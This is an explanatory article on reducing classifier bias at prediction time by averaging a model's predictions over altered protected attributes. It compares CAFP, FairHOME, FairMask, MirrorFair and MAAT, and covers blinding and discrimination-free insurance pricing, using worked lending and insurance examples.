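# Reducing bias at prediction time by changing protected attributes in the input and combining the predictions

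## What does it mean to correct a model's bias at prediction time?

Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning models to score people on things such as how likely they are to repay a loan. These models learn from past records and often treat groups differently. For example, women may get lower scores than men in the same financial position. Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to reduce these differences, and most of them change either the data the model learns from or the way it learns. A smaller group of methods adjusts the predictions without changing the trained model. For each decision, the operator runs the person's record through the model several times, with a different sex, race or age each time, and combines the predictions into one.

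As an example, a lender uses a classifier f(x,a) to score loan applicants. The score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the applicant will repay, and the lender approves everyone who scores above a threshold of 0.5. Here a is the applicant's value of a protected attribute A, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which the decision should not depend, and x is everything else the model receives about the applicant. Which attributes should be protected depends on the application, as Bellamy, Dey and colleagues point out in *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced IBM's fairness toolkit of the same name.

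The table shows twelve invented applicants. Both scores in a row come from the same model and the same x, with only the sex entered changed. The lender acts on the score that matches the applicant's actual sex.

| Applicant | Sex | Race | Score as a woman, f(x,0) | Score as a man, f(x,1) | Decision | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | white | 0.72 | 0.80 | approve | yes |
| 2 | woman | white | 0.56 | 0.64 | approve | yes |
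| 3 | woman | white | 0.30 | 0.38 | refuse | no |
| 4 | woman | non-white | 0.47 | 0.55 | refuse | yes |
| 5 | woman | non-white | 0.40 | 0.48 | refuse | yes |
| 6 | woman | non-white | 0.22 | 0.30 | refuse | no |
| 7 | man | white | 0.70 | 0.78 | approve | yes |
| 8 | man | white | 0.58 | 0.66 | approve | yes |
| 9 | man | white | 0.47 | 0.55 | approve | no |
| 10 | man | non-white | 0.54 | 0.62 | approve | yes |
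| 11 | man | non-white | 0.36 | 0.44 | refuse | yes |
| 12 | man | non-white | 0.27 | 0.35 | refuse | no |

Entering "man" instead of "woman" adds 0.08 to every score. This doesn't change the decision for most applicants, but applicants 4 and 9 are close to the threshold. Given their other features, either of them would score 0.47 as a woman and 0.55 as a man, so the lender treats them differently only because of their sex. It rejects the woman, who would have repaid, and lends to the man, who defaults.

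### How group differences get into a score

The 0.08 is an example of direct dependence, which is the change in a model's output when only the protected attribute changes. It accounts for only part of the difference between the groups. The women in the table score 0.445 on average and the men 0.567, a gap of 0.122. If the lender had entered all the men as women, they would still have averaged 0.487, so about a third of the gap comes from x.

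One way x can carry such a difference is through proxies, which are features that hold information about the protected attribute. *FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) gives the example of residential zip codes, which may correlate with race for historical reasons, so a lender that relies on them can disadvantage a racial group without recording anyone's race. Less obvious proxies appear in the Adult dataset, a file of 1994 US census records that researchers use to train models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026), which proposes one of the averaging methods, notes that education, capital gains and marital status all correlate moderately with sex in this dataset.

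Bias can also come from the labels. A model learns to reproduce the outcomes in its training records, which may contain errors or the results of earlier discrimination. For example, if managers underrated women in the past, a hiring model that predicts their ratings perfectly will also underrate women.

Finally, the data may be worse for some groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe a lender with little or no training data on one group. Its model selects qualified applicants in the well-documented group but chooses badly in the other, and this can happen even when it accepts the same percentage of both.

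Biased labels and sparse data can bias a model during training, and that bias then affects the score through the protected attribute a, the other features x, or both. Peng and colleagues conjecture that the protected attribute is irrelevant to the task and that models use it as a proxy for something else. In the Adult data, for instance, men tend to have higher capital gains and work longer hours. If they are right, a model may have come to depend directly on sex as a shortcut for features it could have used instead. Methods that vary only a can detect and offset the model's direct dependence on a, whatever its origin, including bad labels. They leave in place any bias the model has learned through features such as zip code or employment history, because x is the same in every version of the input.

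### Measuring the difference

In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications and counted 109 fairness measures in the 324 that ran experiments. The average publication used two, and 45% used only one. Five measures are enough to follow the literature on prediction-time ensembles.

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, with a = 0 for women and a = 1 for men. Four of the measures compare rates between the groups:

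- the approval rate, R(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), which is 2/6 for women and 4/6 for men;
- the true-positive rate, TPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, which is 2/4 for women and 3/4 for men;
- the false-positive rate, FPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0), the share of future defaulters whom it approves, which is 0/2 for women and 1/2 for men.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the twelve applicants |
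|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | share of applicants whose decision changes when only a changes | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Statistical parity difference | R(0) − R(1) | 2/6 − 4/6 = −0.33 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR(0) − TPR(1) | 2/4 − 3/4 = −0.25 |
| Equalized odds difference | the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, ignoring signs | max(0.25, 0.50) = 0.50 |
| Average odds difference | ½ [(FPR(0) − FPR(1)) + (TPR(0) − TPR(1))] | ½ (−0.50 − 0.25) = −0.375 |

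The flip rate is the only one of the five measures that isolates direct dependence on sex. Computing it doesn't require knowing who repaid. Only the decisions for applicants 4 and 9 flip. A model with a flip rate of zero can still produce a large gap in approvals, because it can ignore sex but use proxies for it. A model that favours men on some applications and women on others may approve both groups equally often, even though sex decides many individual cases. Yet researchers seldom report such a test. Hort and colleagues found that seven publications checked whether people identical except for the protected attribute got different predictions, while 136 used statistical parity difference.

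Statistical parity difference, which some papers call demographic parity difference, also needs no repayment data. Hardt and colleagues object to parity as a goal because it permits the lender in their example to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and because it can rule out a perfect model. In the table, four of six women and four of six men would repay, so a perfect model, which approves exactly the people who would repay, would show no gap. If five of the women would repay, the same model would have a statistical parity difference of +0.17.

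Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as alternatives that a perfect model always satisfies. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true-positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Both depend on accurate labels, which may be biased or unavailable, as the Alan Turing Institute cautions in *Equal Opportunity Difference*. A real lender could not complete the last column of the table of applicants, because it does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. And if the labels record past discrimination, a model that reproduces that discrimination will count as fair under both measures.

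The abbreviation "EOD" can refer to two different measures. Arévalo and Oliva use it for equalized odds difference, which they and Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, compute as the greater of the two gaps. Peng and colleagues use it for equal opportunity difference, as do Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Diversity Drives Fairness*, the paper that introduced the ensemble method FairHOME. For the twelve applicants, equalized odds difference is 0.50 and equal opportunity difference is −0.25. Formulas for equalized odds also differ. Hort and colleagues add the two gaps instead of taking the larger, which would give −0.75.

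The documentation of AIF360, the AI Fairness 360 software, defines average odds difference as a signed average, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model approves women who would repay a loan 20 percentage points less often than men who would repay, and women who would default 20 points more often than men who would default. The model is plainly worse at judging women, as one would expect if it had little data on them, yet its signed average odds difference is zero. AIF360's "average odds error" averages the absolute gaps instead, which gives 0.20 for the same model. Arévalo and Oliva define average odds difference with absolute values but report negative numbers in their results, so those figures must come from the signed version.

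All of this treats sex as the only attribute that matters. An intersectional subgroup consists of people who share a combination of protected attributes, such as non-white women, and its members may fare worse than figures for either attribute suggest. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known study of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that darker-skinned women were the most frequently misclassified. To capture such cases they use a worst-case gap, the difference between the best-treated and the worst-treated subgroup s:

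max over s of P(Ŷ = 1 | s) − min over s of P(Ŷ = 1 | s)

In the table, the lender approves all three white men, two of three white women, one of three non-white men and none of the non-white women. The worst-case gap is 1.00, the largest possible, while the gap is 0.33 by sex alone and 0.67 by race alone. Chen and colleagues define similar worst-case versions of equal opportunity difference and average odds difference. They also define an average-case measure, the mean distance between each subgroup's rate and that of the whole population, which is 0.33 here. Subgroups shrink quickly as more attributes are combined, and a worst-case gap depends on the two most extreme subgroups, so a few people can change it substantially in a small dataset.

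### Before, during or after training

Fairness researchers group their methods by the stage at which they are applied. Pre-processing changes the training data. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists methods such as giving some training records more weight than others, correcting labels, and selecting or transforming features. In-processing changes how the model learns, for instance by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions and penalizing the first when the second succeeds. Post-processing starts from a trained model. In the survey by Hort and colleagues, 123 publications used pre-processing, 212 used in-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some counted more than once.

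How an operator can correct bias depends largely on what it controls. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) explains that pre-processing requires the training data, though not necessarily the model. In-processing requires control of the training. An operator who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs is left with post-processing, as Bellamy and colleagues observe. This position is common because, as Arévalo and Oliva write, many companies rent their models as cloud services that return only predictions, so the customer has neither the model's internal parameters nor its training data. Other operators could retrain their models but prefer not to. Hardt and colleagues chose to correct predictions after training to avoid adding complexity to a training pipeline that may already be complex, and Chen and colleagues make a similar case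 for software already in use.

Most post-processing methods work on the model's output. Hardt and colleagues set a different threshold for each group. Reject option classification, another established method, gives the favourable decision to applicants from the disadvantaged group whose scores fall near the threshold. Both methods need to know the applicant's group, and both deliberately apply different rules to different groups. The ensembles instead change the protected attribute in the input and combine the resulting predictions by the same rule for everyone. Only two of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues had collected by July 2022 modified the inputs to a trained model. Unlike the output-based methods, the ensembles require a model that takes the protected attribute as an input.

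Arévalo and Oliva call the altered input a "counterfactual", but they change only the protected attribute and leave the woman's income, job history and everything else in x as they are. A causal counterfactual is the application she would have submitted had she been a man. Every feature that sex influences would also change, so constructing one requires a causal model of those influences.

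## How are the altered copies made and their predictions combined?

The simplest ensemble deals with one protected attribute that has two values. Arévalo and Oliva call theirs Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions, or CAFP. It scores a person in three steps:

1. Enter a = 0 with the person's other features and record f(x,0).
2. Enter a = 1 with the same features and record f(x,1).
3. Return the mean, f̂(x) = ½ [f(x,0) + f(x,1)].

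The operator then applies a threshold to the mean, as it did to the original score. The mean is the same whichever of the two inputs is the person's real record, so the operator doesn't need to know the person's sex, provided the model accepts either value. This mean is an attribute-averaged prediction, which averages f(x,a) over all values of a. CAFP weights the values equally, but an operator could instead weight them by their shares of the population.

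For the twelve loan applicants, averaging raises each woman's score by 0.04 and lowers each man's by the same amount. Applicants 4 and 9 both end up at 0.51, and the lender approves both. Applicant 4 gains a loan, and no other decision changes. The gap between the average scores of women and men falls from 0.122 to 0.042, and the remaining gap comes from x. If the lender swapped the attribute without averaging, applicant 4 would score 0.55 and applicant 9 would score 0.47, so sex would still decide both cases, with the advantage reversed.

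CAFP works only with models that return probabilities and only with binary attributes. Arévalo and Oliva say that extending it to attributes with more than two values, or to combinations such as sex and race, is non-trivial, and they leave this to future work.

### Several attributes at once

FairHOME, the earlier method of Chen and colleagues, already handles combinations. The last four letters of its name stand for "higher order mutation ensemble". In software engineering, a mutant is an altered version of something, and a higher-order mutant is one that has undergone more than one alteration. Here the thing altered is a person's record. Each altered copy must differ from the original in at least one protected attribute and match it in every other feature, and FairHOME generates all the copies that meet these conditions. If there are d protected attributes with k₁, k₂, …, k_d possible values,

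number of altered copies = k₁ × k₂ × … × k_d − 1

The number of altered copies is the product of the number of values each attribute can take, minus one for the person's own combination. Two binary attributes give three copies, and three give seven. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands would give 39.

FairHOME uses only combinations of protected attribute values that occur in the training data, to avoid invalid inputs and keep the number of copies manageable. The formula therefore gives the maximum number of copies. The operator needs access to the protected attributes in the training data, but not to the other features or the labels.

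Take applicant 4, a non-white woman, and suppose that entering "white" instead of "non-white" adds 0.06 to her score.

| Version of applicant 4 | What changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-white woman | nothing | 0.47 | refuse |
| non-white man | sex | 0.55 | approve |
| white woman | race | 0.53 | approve |
| white man | sex and race | 0.61 | approve |

Chen and colleagues offer three combination rules. Write pᵢ for the score of version i:

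- **Majority vote**, the default, refuses the applicant if the model refuses more than half of the versions, and otherwise approves.
- **Averaging** refuses the applicant if the mean of the pᵢ is below 0.5.
- **Weighted averaging** applies the same test to W = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = |pᵢ − 0.5|.

Applicant 4 wins the vote three to one, her mean score is 0.54 and her weighted average is 0.57, so she gets the loan under all three rules. With a single binary attribute, FairHOME's averaging rule is the same formula as CAFP's, so FairHOME provides the extension to several attributes that Arévalo and Oliva leave open.

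Chen and colleagues made the vote the default because it is simple and uses only the decisions. It therefore works on a service that returns "approve" or "refuse" without a score, where neither kind of averaging is possible.

All four predictions come from the same trained model. Chen and colleagues train no new models and list this among FairHOME's main advantages. *FairRF* (2026), which compares a newer method with FairHOME, wrongly describes FairHOME as training a separate classifier on each altered version of the dataset. An operator who relied on that description would conclude that FairHOME can't be used on a rented model, even though that is one of the cases it suits best.

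### When the combination rules disagree

If every version of a person scores on the same side of 0.5, the three rules lead to the same decision. They can differ only for people whose decision depends on their protected attributes, the people the method is meant to help. The table shows four invented cases.

| Scores of the four versions | Majority vote | Mean | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
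| 0.55, 0.52, 0.51, 0.10 | 3 of 4, approve | 0.42, refuse | 0.17, refuse |
| 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.20 | 2 of 4, approve | 0.45, refuse | 0.34, refuse |
| 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0.30 | 3 of 4, approve | 0.51, approve | 0.45, refuse |
| 0.49, 0.48, 0.47, 0.92 | 1 of 4, refuse | 0.59, approve | 0.86, approve |

The differences come from how much each rule counts the distance from the threshold. Let dᵢ = pᵢ − 0.5. The vote looks only at whether each dᵢ is positive or negative. The mean adds up the dᵢ themselves. For the weighted average, a little algebra gives

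W − 0.5 = Σ dᵢ|dᵢ| / Σ |dᵢ|

so the decision depends on the sum of the squared distances, each with its original sign. A version far from the threshold can outweigh three versions close to it under the mean, and does so more easily under the weighted average. In the first row, the version that scores 0.10 carries 83% of the weight.

Chen and colleagues chose these weights because earlier research had found that predictions near the threshold are more prone to bias. That is a fair reason to distrust borderline scores in general, but it applies less well to several versions of one person. The versions in the first row differ only in their protected attributes. If three score just above 0.5 and the fourth scores 0.10, direct dependence has affected the fourth most, yet the rule gives it the most influence.

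The three rules reduced group differences by similar amounts on benchmark data. However, Chen and colleagues compared them using group-level measures, and two rules can produce the same approval rates while approving different people.

The second row of the table shows a tie. FairHOME predicts the unfavourable outcome only when more than half of the versions receive that prediction, so a tie counts as favourable. Chen and colleagues regard the vote as usable because two or more protected attributes always give at least four versions. One binary attribute gives only two versions, which either agree or tie.

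A vote among four versions can also tie, and such ties may not be rare. Suppose a model uses sex and ignores race. The four scores then form two identical pairs, one for the versions entered as a woman and one for those entered as a man. Everyone whose decision depends on sex gets a two-to-two tie, and FairHOME approves them all. If the model always favours men, every applicant gets the decision they would get if entered as a man. Averaging would approve some of the tied applicants and refuse others, depending on how far each pair of scores is from the threshold. Five of the six datasets in the FairHOME experiments have two protected attributes, so this kind of tie can occur in them.

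In lending, the tie rule helps applicants. In other settings, its effect depends on which outcome the developers labelled as favourable. In one FairHOME dataset, which records whether credit-card customers default, "default" is listed as the favourable label, so a tie becomes a prediction that the customer will fail to pay.

### Why the flip rate is always zero

Whichever rule the operator picks, the combined result has the form

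g(x) = C({f(x,a′) : a′ in the list of combinations})

where C is the rule. Two people with the same x produce the same set of scores. None of the rules distinguishes the score of the real record from the scores of the copies, so both people receive the same result, whatever their sex or race. Changing someone's protected attributes therefore never changes the decision, and the flip rate is zero.

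The method is designed to guarantee equal treatment for people whose records otherwise match, and it does so for every model f, including one that has learned nothing useful. A flip rate of zero in an experiment therefore confirms only that the programmers implemented the method correctly. The flip rate of the original model is more informative, because the ensemble can change the decision about a person only if the original model gives different decisions for different versions of that person.

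In one case, FairHOME can give different decisions to people with the same x, because it makes copies only for combinations of protected attributes that appear in the training data. Suppose the training data contain no non-white women over 70, and such a woman applies. FairHOME scores her real record along with the copies, so her set of scores includes one that a white man with the same x would not have, and the two can receive different decisions. An operator can avoid this by fixing one list of combinations in advance and using it for everyone.

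### Does the ensemble add diversity?

Chen and colleagues explain FairHOME by analogy with human decision-making. They cite social-science research on multicultural conflict, social diversity and diversity management in public organizations to support the view that diversity can foster fairness. In their account, the altered copies bring "diverse perspectives" to each decision.

The analogy to a diverse committee doesn't match what the algorithm does. Committee members can correct one another because they may know different things and make different mistakes. FairHOME's predictions for an applicant all come from one model, trained on one set of records, and all start from the same x. When applicant 4 is scored as a white man, the same model estimates how likely she would be to repay if those two entries in her record were different.

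The simplest case is an additive model, f(x,a) = g(x) + h(a), where g(x) is the contribution of the other features and h(a) that of the protected attributes. The mean over k combinations is

g(x) + (1/k) Σ h(a′)

Everyone now receives the same constant instead of their own h(a), while g(x) and any bias it contains are unchanged. The improvement comes entirely from removing the differences in h(a).

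Adding an attribute that the model ignores can distinguish between the two explanations. If the model ignores race, adding race to the list doubles the number of versions, but each score appears twice, so the vote shares, the mean and the weighted average do not change. If diversity were the cause, the extra versions should make the result fairer.

Averaging is closer to getting a second opinion when the model learns different rules for different groups. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, might count a gap in employment against women but not against men. The score f(x,0) then depends mostly on what the model learned from women's records and f(x,1) on what it learned from men's, so their average draws on both. However, both scores come from the same labels, and the pattern learned from men may fit women badly.

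Chen and colleagues also base FairHOME on two ideas that describe it accurately without the analogy. The first, from fairness testing, is to change a protected attribute directly and see whether the prediction changes. The second, "input debugging", is that engineers can sometimes fix a software problem by adjusting the inputs and leaving the program alone.

### FairMask, MirrorFair and MAAT

Three other methods use similar techniques, and researchers often test them against one another. FairMask, from Peng and colleagues, also changes the protected attribute in the input, but it makes only one prediction per person, so there is nothing to combine. It trains a set of auxiliary models to predict the protected attribute from x. When a new application arrives, these models predict the applicant's sex by weighted vote, and FairMask replaces the recorded value with that prediction. The decision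 model then computes f(x,m(x)), where m(x) is the predicted sex.

Peng and colleagues give the example of a woman who works long hours. A biased model may underrate her because of her sex, but FairMask predicts "man" from her hours, which raises her score. Among the twelve applicants, only those whose records look like a man's get the extra 0.08, whereas averaging would give all twelve 0.04. FairMask thus makes the scores depend on proxies for sex, such as working hours, instead of on sex directly.

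We can learn little from FairMask's flip rate, because it can drop to zero without any decision changing. If m(x) predicted everyone's sex correctly, FairMask would enter the true value each time and every decision would stay the same. The flip rate would still drop to zero, because changing the recorded sex has no effect on m(x). Peng and colleagues report a flip rate of 0 for FairMask on Adult and several other standard datasets, which also follows from the design.

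*MirrorFair* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) copies the training data, flips the protected attribute in every record, leaves the other features and the labels unchanged, and trains a second decision model, the "mirror model", on the result. At prediction time both models receive the applicant's real record, and the basic version of MirrorFair averages their scores.

Averaging the scores of the original and mirror models is nearly the same calculation as CAFP. The mirror model is trained on men's records marked "woman" and women's records marked "man", so it scores a woman roughly as the original model would score a man with the same x. If swapping the 0 and 1 codes for sex makes no difference to the learning algorithm, the match is exact and the two methods give the same average. Random forests and neural networks are trained with some randomness, so for them the match is approximate.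 CAFP gets the second score by changing the input, so it doesn't need the training data or a second round of training.

MirrorFair departs from CAFP near the threshold. Xiao and colleagues first compare the two models' scores across a test set and sort each task into one of three types:

- If the difference is about the same size for everyone, as with the 0.08 in the lending example, MirrorFair uses the plain average.
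- If the two models almost always agree to within 0.05, it gives a favourable decision to members of the disadvantaged group who score between 0.45 and 0.55.
- If the difference varies irregularly, it gives members of the disadvantaged group in that band the higher of their two scores.

Outside the band, everyone gets the average. Like FairHOME's weights, these rules are based on the finding about bias near the threshold, and they resemble reject option classification. They also require the operator to know each applicant's group, which removes the guarantee of equal treatment. For example, a model that ignores sex might score a man and a woman with identical records at 0.47. The two models agree, so MirrorFair approves the woman and refuses the man. The correction therefore raises the flip rate above the original model's rate of zero.

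With two protected attributes, Xiao and colleagues propose either flipping both at once to train one mirror model or flipping each separately to train two. Neither option covers all four combinations of the attributes. Suppose each mirror model gives the same score as the original model would with the relevant attribute flipped. For applicant 4 in the earlier table, averaging the original model with separate mirror models for sex and race gives her (0.47 + 0.55 + 0.53)/3 = 0.52. A white man with the same x gets (0.61 + 0.53 + 0.55)/3 = 0.56. The gap between them shrinks from 0.14 to about 0.05, whereas FairHOME's averaging rule gives both applicants 0.54.

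*MAAT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines models with different aims. A "performance model" learns from the original training data. A "fairness model" learns from a reduced set in which the favourable outcome is equally common in both groups. MAAT creates this set by removing records with favourable outcomes from the advantaged group and records with unfavourable outcomes from the disadvantaged group, while keeping the ratio of the groups constant.

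In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. With 200 men and 100 women at those rates, MAAT would remove 40 of the 62 high-earning men and 20 of the 89 lower-earning women. That leaves 22 high earners among 160 men and 11 among 80 women, or 13.75% of each group. The fairness model and the performance model then both score the applicant's unaltered record, and MAAT averages their probabilities. If there are several protected attributes, MAAT trains a fairness model for each and averages the probabilities from all of them and the performance model.

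Diversity is a better description of MAAT, because its models learned from different data and can make different errors. The fairness model may also learn to give less weight to features such as working hours, which altering the protected attribute in the input cannot achieve. However, MAAT requires the training data and at least one additional model. Both models also receive the applicant's real sex and may depend on it, so a man and a woman with the same x can still get different scores.

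## Why average over the protected attribute instead of deleting it?

The simplest way to give a man and a woman with the same x the same score is to delete sex from the data and train the model on everything else. This common method is called blinding. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reports that all commonly used predictive algorithms in the United States exclude race, and that many also exclude correlates of race such as employment and education. A blinded model has a flip rate of zero, like an ensemble, but needs only one prediction per person. The argument for averaging is that blinding changes how the model uses the remaining features.

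### What a blinded model learns instead

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) illustrates this with bank clerks who set interest rates. A fair clerk charges β₀ − x₁, where β₀ is a base rate and x₁ is the applicant's relative salary. A clerk who discriminates charges β₀ − x₁ − z, where z is positive for white applicants and negative for everyone else. Neither clerk looks at the applicant's zip code, x₂, but white applicants tend to live in wealthier areas, so x₂ and z have a positive correlation r.

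The bank now trains a linear model on the second clerk's decisions. If the data include race, the model reproduces the clerk's rule. If the bank deletes race first, the best-fitting model (with x₂ and z on the same scale) is

ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r x₂

This model charges people more for living in a poorer area, which the clerk never did. It does so because zip code predicts race and therefore helps predict the clerk's decisions, and nobody at the bank has to intend it. Grabowicz and colleagues compare the result to redlining, the practice of denying loans to racial groups based on where they live.

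Statisticians know this effect as omitted-variable bias. If the true relationship is y = α + βx + γa, a regression that leaves out a gives x the coefficient

β + γ · Cov(x,a) / Var(x)

The coefficient is wrong whenever the attribute affects the outcome and correlates with x. A model with many features can combine several weak correlations into a good guess at the missing attribute, so the problem tends to grow with the amount of data.

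Deleting the proxies as well is rarely an option. Yang and Dobbie argue that an algorithm without race or any of its correlates is unlikely to work, because nearly all inputs correlate with race. Some proxies also help predict the outcome directly. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) contrast two features that a health insurer might use. A customer's native language may reveal their ethnicity but have little to do with their medical costs. Diabetes can also be more common in some ethnic groups, but it raises costs directly. Dropping diabetes would lose information about risk, so Lindholm and colleagues look for a way to keep such a feature while preventing it from acting as a proxy for ethnicity.

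### Three prices for the same customer

Insurance is a natural place to study the problem, because European Union law requires premiums that do not depend on sex. Lindholm and colleagues define three prices for a customer whose claims will cost an unknown amount Y:

| Price | Formula | What the insurer uses |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | μ(x,a) = E[Y \| x,a] | everything, including the protected attribute |
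| Unaware | μ(x) = Σ μ(x,a) P(a \| x) | only x |
| Discrimination-free | h*(x) = Σ μ(x,a) P*(a) | the best-estimate model, averaged over a |

Both sums run over all values a of the protected attribute. The best-estimate price is the most accurate of the three, but it differs for men and women.

A blinded model estimates the unaware price, which is the expected cost of people with features x. Its formula follows from the law of total expectation. For example, the average cost of smokers is the average for smoking women and the average for smoking men, weighted by the share of each sex among smokers. These shares, P(a | x), bring sex back into the price. The model doesn't need to predict anyone's sex explicitly for this to happen, because the cost data already reflect the mix of men and women at each x.

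The discrimination-free price uses the same weights, P*(a), for every x. The insurer can choose them, and the usual choice is the attribute's distribution among all customers, P(a). With that choice, the price is the attribute-averaged prediction. When x and the attribute are independent, P(a | x) equals P(a), so the unaware and averaged prices are equal.

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, half of them men. A quarter of the customers smoke, and 80% of the smokers are men. Men cost 40 more than women, and smokers cost 100 more than non-smokers.

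| | Women | Men | Unaware price | Averaged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | cost 100 (45 people) | cost 140 (30 people) | 116 | 120 |
| Smokers | cost 200 (5 people) | cost 240 (20 people) | 232 | 220 |
| Difference due to smoking | 100 | 100 | 116 | 100 |

The unaware price for smokers is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 240 = 232. For non-smokers, 40% of whom are men, it is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 140 = 116. Smoking therefore appears to add 116 to the price, when it adds only 100. The extra 16 is the additional 40 that men cost, multiplied by the 40-percentage-point difference in the share of men between smokers and non-smokers. A woman who smokes pays this extra 16 because most smokers are men. The averaged price gives each sex a weight of one half for both smokers and non-smokers, so it recovers the true effect of 100.

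Blinding can also make a feature look less important than it is. If 80% of the smokers were women, the unaware prices would be 124 and 208, a difference of only 84, because smokers would get a discount for probably being women. The averaged prices would still be 120 and 220, a difference of 100.

Lindholm and colleagues found the same distortion in a model trained on data. They simulated 100,000 health insurance customers, of whom 45% were women, and made 80% of the smokers women. Only women aged 20 to 40 had costs related to childbirth, and smoking had no effect on those costs. A neural network trained without sex as an input still predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers. When sex was included as an input, the network's predictions of those costs did not depend on smoking, and this remained true after averaging them over sex.

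### From job placement to machine learning

Economists proposed this solution before fairness became a large field in machine learning. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, considered models that must not use race, sex or age but include contentious variables correlated with them, such as zip codes and credit scores. Their method removes the proxy effects and predicts more accurately than a model without those contentious variables. They demonstrated it on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to direct unemployed people to job-search help. Lindholm and colleagues call the procedure essentially the same as their own and note that other researchers applied it to car insurance in 2016.

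Lindholm and colleagues added a probabilistic theory, under which a price avoids indirect discrimination if it is the expected cost under some probability distribution in which x and the protected attribute are independent. The averaged price satisfies this definition almost by construction, whatever model the insurer starts from. In their simulation, a simpler regression model predicted childbirth costs badly, but averaging still produced prices that were equal for men and women and did not use smoking to infer sex.

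They also proved that, under certain causal assumptions, the averaged price with population weights equals E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected cost if an intervention set everyone's x to the same value. The assumptions are that sex may influence both smoking and medical costs, that smoking influences costs, and that no unmeasured factor affects more than one of these. In the example, if all 100 customers smoked, they would cost 220 on average, because half of them would still be men. If none smoked, they would cost 120. The assumption about unmeasured factors is hard to satisfy. If smokers also drink more and the insurer has no data on drinking, the averaged price will count some of the cost of drinking as a cost of smoking, for the same reason that the unaware price counts some of the cost of being a man as a cost of smoking.

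Grabowicz and colleagues introduced the idea to fair machine learning as the "marginal interventional mixture", Σ f(x,a) P(a). This is the averaged price with population weights and a trained model f in place of μ. They wanted a model that ignores the protected attribute and otherwise uses x exactly as the original model does, and they proved two results about how well the mixture does this.

The first concerns the average effect of changing a person's features from x to x′ while drawing a at random from the population. In the original model this effect is

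Σ f(x′,a) P(a) − Σ f(x,a) P(a)

which is also the difference between the mixture's own predictions for x′ and x. The mixture therefore preserves the effect exactly. The other result uses SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction into contributions from each feature. Among all possible weights, P(a) minimizes the change in the combined contribution of x. The proof expands the model as a Taylor series, so it covers smooth models such as logistic regression but not decision trees, whose outputs change in steps.

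These theorems guarantee that the mixture stays faithful to the original model, so if the original gives too much weight to zip code for some reason unrelated to the missing attribute, the mixture does too. In the bank example, averaging over race works as intended. It turns β₀ − x₁ − z into β₀ − x₁ minus the mean of z. That mean is zero, so the result is the fair clerk's rule.

In a follow-up paper, *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023) ask when averaging recovers fair decisions from unfair training data. They suppose that someone has added an amount to each fair decision that depends only on the person's protected attributes. They prove that a suitably weighted average of the trained model's predictions then minimizes the expected error on fair data, even though the model is not trained on any. These weights equal the population weights under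 certain conditions, but not always. The theorem would not cover a manager who penalizes gaps in employment only when the candidate is a woman, because the size of that penalty depends on x as well as on sex.

CAFP uses the same formula with weights of one half. Arévalo and Oliva present it as, to their knowledge, the first post-processing technique to put counterfactual fairness into practice through model-agnostic averaging. They mention none of these earlier papers in their review of related work. The averaging step had appeared in economics 15 years earlier, and the mixture of Grabowicz and colleagues is also a post-processing method that works with any model. Arévalo and Oliva can therefore claim novelty only for the bounds and experiments they add to the averaging.

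### Choosing the weights

In the smoking example, smoking adds 100 to the price under any fixed weights, because men cost 40 more than women whether or not they smoke. The weights affect only the general level of prices. An insurer that entered everyone as a woman would charge non-smokers 100 and smokers 200, and one that entered everyone as a man would charge them 140 and 240.

With an additive model like this one, premiums averaged using population weights add up to exactly what the customers cost. The total is 75 × 120 + 25 × 220 = 14,500, or 145 per customer. Equal weights work here only because half the customers are men. If 30% were men, the sex difference would add 12 to the average cost, but equal weights would add 20 to every premium, so the insurer would overcharge by an average of 8 per customer.

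When the effects are not additive, even prices averaged with population weights can fail to cover the total cost. Suppose smoking men cost 280 instead of 240. The averaged prices become 120 for non-smokers and 240 for smokers, which brings in 150 per head, while the average cost is 153. The averaging treats sex and smoking as independent, which would make 12.5% of customers smoking men, but the real share is 20%. Each smoking man costs 40 more than an additive model would predict, so the 7.5-point difference in share accounts for the shortfall of 3 per head (40 × 0.075).

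Lindholm and colleagues describe several ways to make up such a shortfall:

| Correction | Non-smokers | Smokers | Collected per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, P*(man) = 0.50 | 120.00 | 240.00 | 150 |
| Add 3 to every premium | 123.00 | 243.00 | 153 |
| Multiply every premium by 1.02 | 122.40 | 244.80 | 153 |
| Change the weights to P*(man) = 0.56 | 122.40 | 244.80 | 153 |

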